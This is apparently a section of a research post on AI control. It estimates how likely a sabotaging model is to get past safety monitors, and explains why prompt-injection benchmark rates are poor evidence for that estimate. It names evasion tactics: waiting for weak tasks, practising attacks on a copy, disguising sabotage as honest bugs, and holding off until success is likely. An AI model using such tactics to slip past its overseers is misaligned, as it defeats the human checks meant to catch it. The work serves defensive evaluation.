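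### How an attacker could raise its chances

The formula assumes that tries are independent, that *p* stays constant, and that the model keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly.

If *p* varies between tasks, the average can overstate or understate a model's chance of success. In the earlier example, one task in ten offers a 10% chance per try and the others offer none, for an average of 1%. A model that has to sabotage a particular task, which it can't choose, has a 1.8% chance when *c* is 50%, close to the 2% for a constant *p*. When *c* is 1%, its chance is 9%, far below the 50% in the table, because more tries don't help on nine tasks in ten.

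A model that can recognise the weak tasks can do honest work until one comes up. Its chance of success is then 18%, even if the company catches half of all failures. That is nine times the chance of a model that can't recognise them but is equally good at sabotage.

Learning has a smaller effect when the company catches most failures, because the model is usually caught before it can learn. Suppose learning from two unnoticed failures raises *p* from 1% to 10%. If *c* is 50%, *S* rises from 2% to 6%.

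Practice on a copy is more dangerous, since it raises *p* before the first real try without triggering any flags. In the replay experiment of Jain and colleagues, attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they were developed on and in 12% of trials on other models. If a model had those chances of success against a monitor after practising, *S* would be 80% for practice on an exact copy and 21% for practice on a different model, with *c* again at 50%. The replay figures are probably too high for a single try, but they show that responding well to failures helps little once the first try usually works.

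Skill at disguise affects both *p* and *c*. Sabotage that looks like an honest bug is more likely to pass the monitor, and an engineer who sees it is more likely to fix it and move on. If better disguise raised *p* from 1% to 5% and lowered *c* from 50% to 10%, *S* would go from 2% to 34%. Estimating *p* and *c* separately, as if they were unrelated, could therefore badly understate the risk.

Finally, the model may not keep trying. If it gives up after one failure, its chance of success is only *p*. A cautious model might not try at all until it expected to succeed, so a long period with no caught attempts is weak evidence that *p* is low.

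### Why an injection study can't supply *p*

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why a published success rate can rarely be used as *p*. A success rate estimates a quantity that depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack, the definition of success and how researchers combine the attempts. Two rates are comparable only if those choices match well enough and both measurements are accurate.

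One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a study that credited one jailbreak with an 89% success rate and a rival with 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the second generated only one. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 will include at least one harmful response 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

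The same problem arises with the PromptGuard result. If every query had the same chance of success, breaking 75% of scenarios within 800 queries would imply a *p* of about 0.17%. But the search had broken about 38% of them by the 45th query, which would imply a *p* of about 1%, six times as high. Neither figure is the chance of success on a first try, because the search improved its texts as it went along.

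A model's injection rate also varies by scenario, so no single rate can represent its weakness as a monitor. Jain and colleagues ran 60 matches for each pairing of a defender and a scenario, always with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. As a defender, Opus gave away a previous user's password in 38 matches but never fell for a fake claim of authority in a paper's rebuttal. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave away the password in 12 matches and fell for the fake authority in 47, so which of the two models looks safer depends on the scenario.

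In one of their scenarios, which is fairly close to monitoring, the defender reviews code and the attacker argues that it should approve a vulnerable example. Within fifteen rounds, attackers won 3 of 15 matches against Opus and 7 of 15 against each of the other two models, or 38% overall, compared with 11% across all 21 scenarios. But the attacker could argue openly with the reviewer and try again after each refusal, so this doesn't give a first-try *p* for hidden sabotage either.

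The code-review scenario also shows how a scoring rule can inflate a success rate. The software counted any verdict of "approved" as a win for the attacker, even when the attacker had submitted a repaired version of the code. Two of the 13 wins in the experiment on feedback involved repaired code. Under the same rule, a study of monitors would count correct decisions to pass harmless code as failures.

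Scoring errors matter most when real successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a single try:

measured rate = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Here *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures it counts as successes. Suppose the true rate *p* is 1%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 2%. The measured rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true one, and most of the recorded successes are mistakes. The judge's errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

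### Removing feedback in steps

Researchers could test whether injection results predict anything about monitors. In other fields of AI evaluation, plausible substitute measures have failed such tests. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes work in which high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well models handled real clinical records. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls a score's ability to predict performance in real use its predictive validity.

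A useful study would give the same attackers two jobs against the same monitors. In one job, the attacker would plant an instruction telling the monitor to give a low score. In the other, it would write sabotage that contained no instruction. Researchers would then repeat both jobs while taking feedback away:

1. The attacker sees the monitor's score and written reasons after each try.
2. It sees only the score.
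3. It sees only whether the monitor flagged the work.
4. It sees no result, but can reread its own earlier attempts.
5. It gets one try and a description of the monitor.
6. It gets one try and no information about the monitor.

The number of tries should stay the same in the first four conditions. Comparing the third with the fourth would separate the effect of seeing the monitor's verdicts from that of remembering earlier attempts, which the experiment by Jain and colleagues could not do. Another condition would let the attacker practise on a different monitor before its one real try.

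If sabotage and injections both succeeded less often as attackers got less feedback, the many injection experiments on feedback would be useful evidence about monitors. If sabotage succeeded about as often on a single try without feedback as it did with full feedback, hiding the monitor's scores would protect a company much less than the injection results suggest.

The attackers would need to prepare separately for each condition. An attacker trained to test its drafts might do badly without tests only because it had never had to judge a draft itself. The study would then overstate the value of feedback.

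Researchers would also have to run the code to confirm that it does harm. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. An attacker rewarded for a low suspicion score can take an even easier shortcut by writing harmless code.

The single-try conditions need the most data. If 300 independent first tries all fail, researchers can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 1%. The tries should also cover many kinds of sabotage, or a weakness in one kind of task could go unnoticed.

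### A fixed false positive rate

Nasr and colleagues did not tune their filters to an acceptable false positive rate. A study of monitors should set each monitor's threshold to flag the same share, say 1%, of one collection of honest outputs, then check the rate on another collection. A measured rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points if the check uses 1,000 honest outputs, and about 0.2 points if it uses 10,000.

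Reporting the results at several false positive rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, would let a company look up the one that matches its review capacity. The honest outputs used to measure those rates should come from the kind of work the company does.

The company can measure *c* itself, probably more easily than *p*. It could plant known sabotage among its flagged changes without telling the reviewers, then record how often they recognise it and how long they take to respond. This would test the reviewers as well as the monitor. The accuracy of the measurement would depend on how realistic the planted sabotage is, and crude examples would make *c* look too high.

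### Whether the two tests rank monitors alike

A company choosing between monitors doesn't need an exact *p* if injection tests put the candidates in the right order. To check whether the tests do this, researchers could rank a set of monitors by how well they resist injections and again by how much sabotage they catch, then calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests of capability and safety and compared how the models ranked on each test. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Tests of the same capability mostly agreed, but tests with the same safety label often agreed only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation was frequently near or below zero.

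Injection resistance and sabotage detection may not go together, even though both count as robustness. Desai and colleagues say that weak agreement between tests doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since one safety label can cover several different properties.

Strong agreement could also mislead. In their data, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as well as a shared concept did. If a study of monitors used the same AI judge for injections and sabotage, the two rankings might agree because of the judge. Scoring one with software checks and the other with human review would reduce that risk.

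Injection resistance and sabotage detection may also go together because both depend on general ability. One widely used bias test ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. If monitors built on stronger models likewise do better at everything, an injection test would add little to what the company already knew from the models' general scores. Researchers should check whether injection resistance still predicts sabotage detection among monitors of similar ability.

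Differences in caution can also make monitors' scores on injections and sabotage misleadingly appear related. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Similarly, a monitor that flags nearly everything would score well on both tests, which is another reason to set monitors to the same false positive rate before ranking them.

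The study would need many monitors. With ten, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and ten versions of the same model would provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. The attacks would also have to be strong enough to produce different scores, because a test on old templates can't rank monitors that all stop every template.

If the rankings did agree, researchers could also use the monitors tested both ways to work out how to correct the results of injection tests. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) recommends this general approach of checking a measure against explicit criteria and then adjusting for its systematic errors. For example, if injection tests consistently gave twice the success rate of direct tests, a company could halve the injection figure for a new monitor to get a rough estimate of *p*, as long as the new monitor resembled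 those in the study and faced no stronger attacker.
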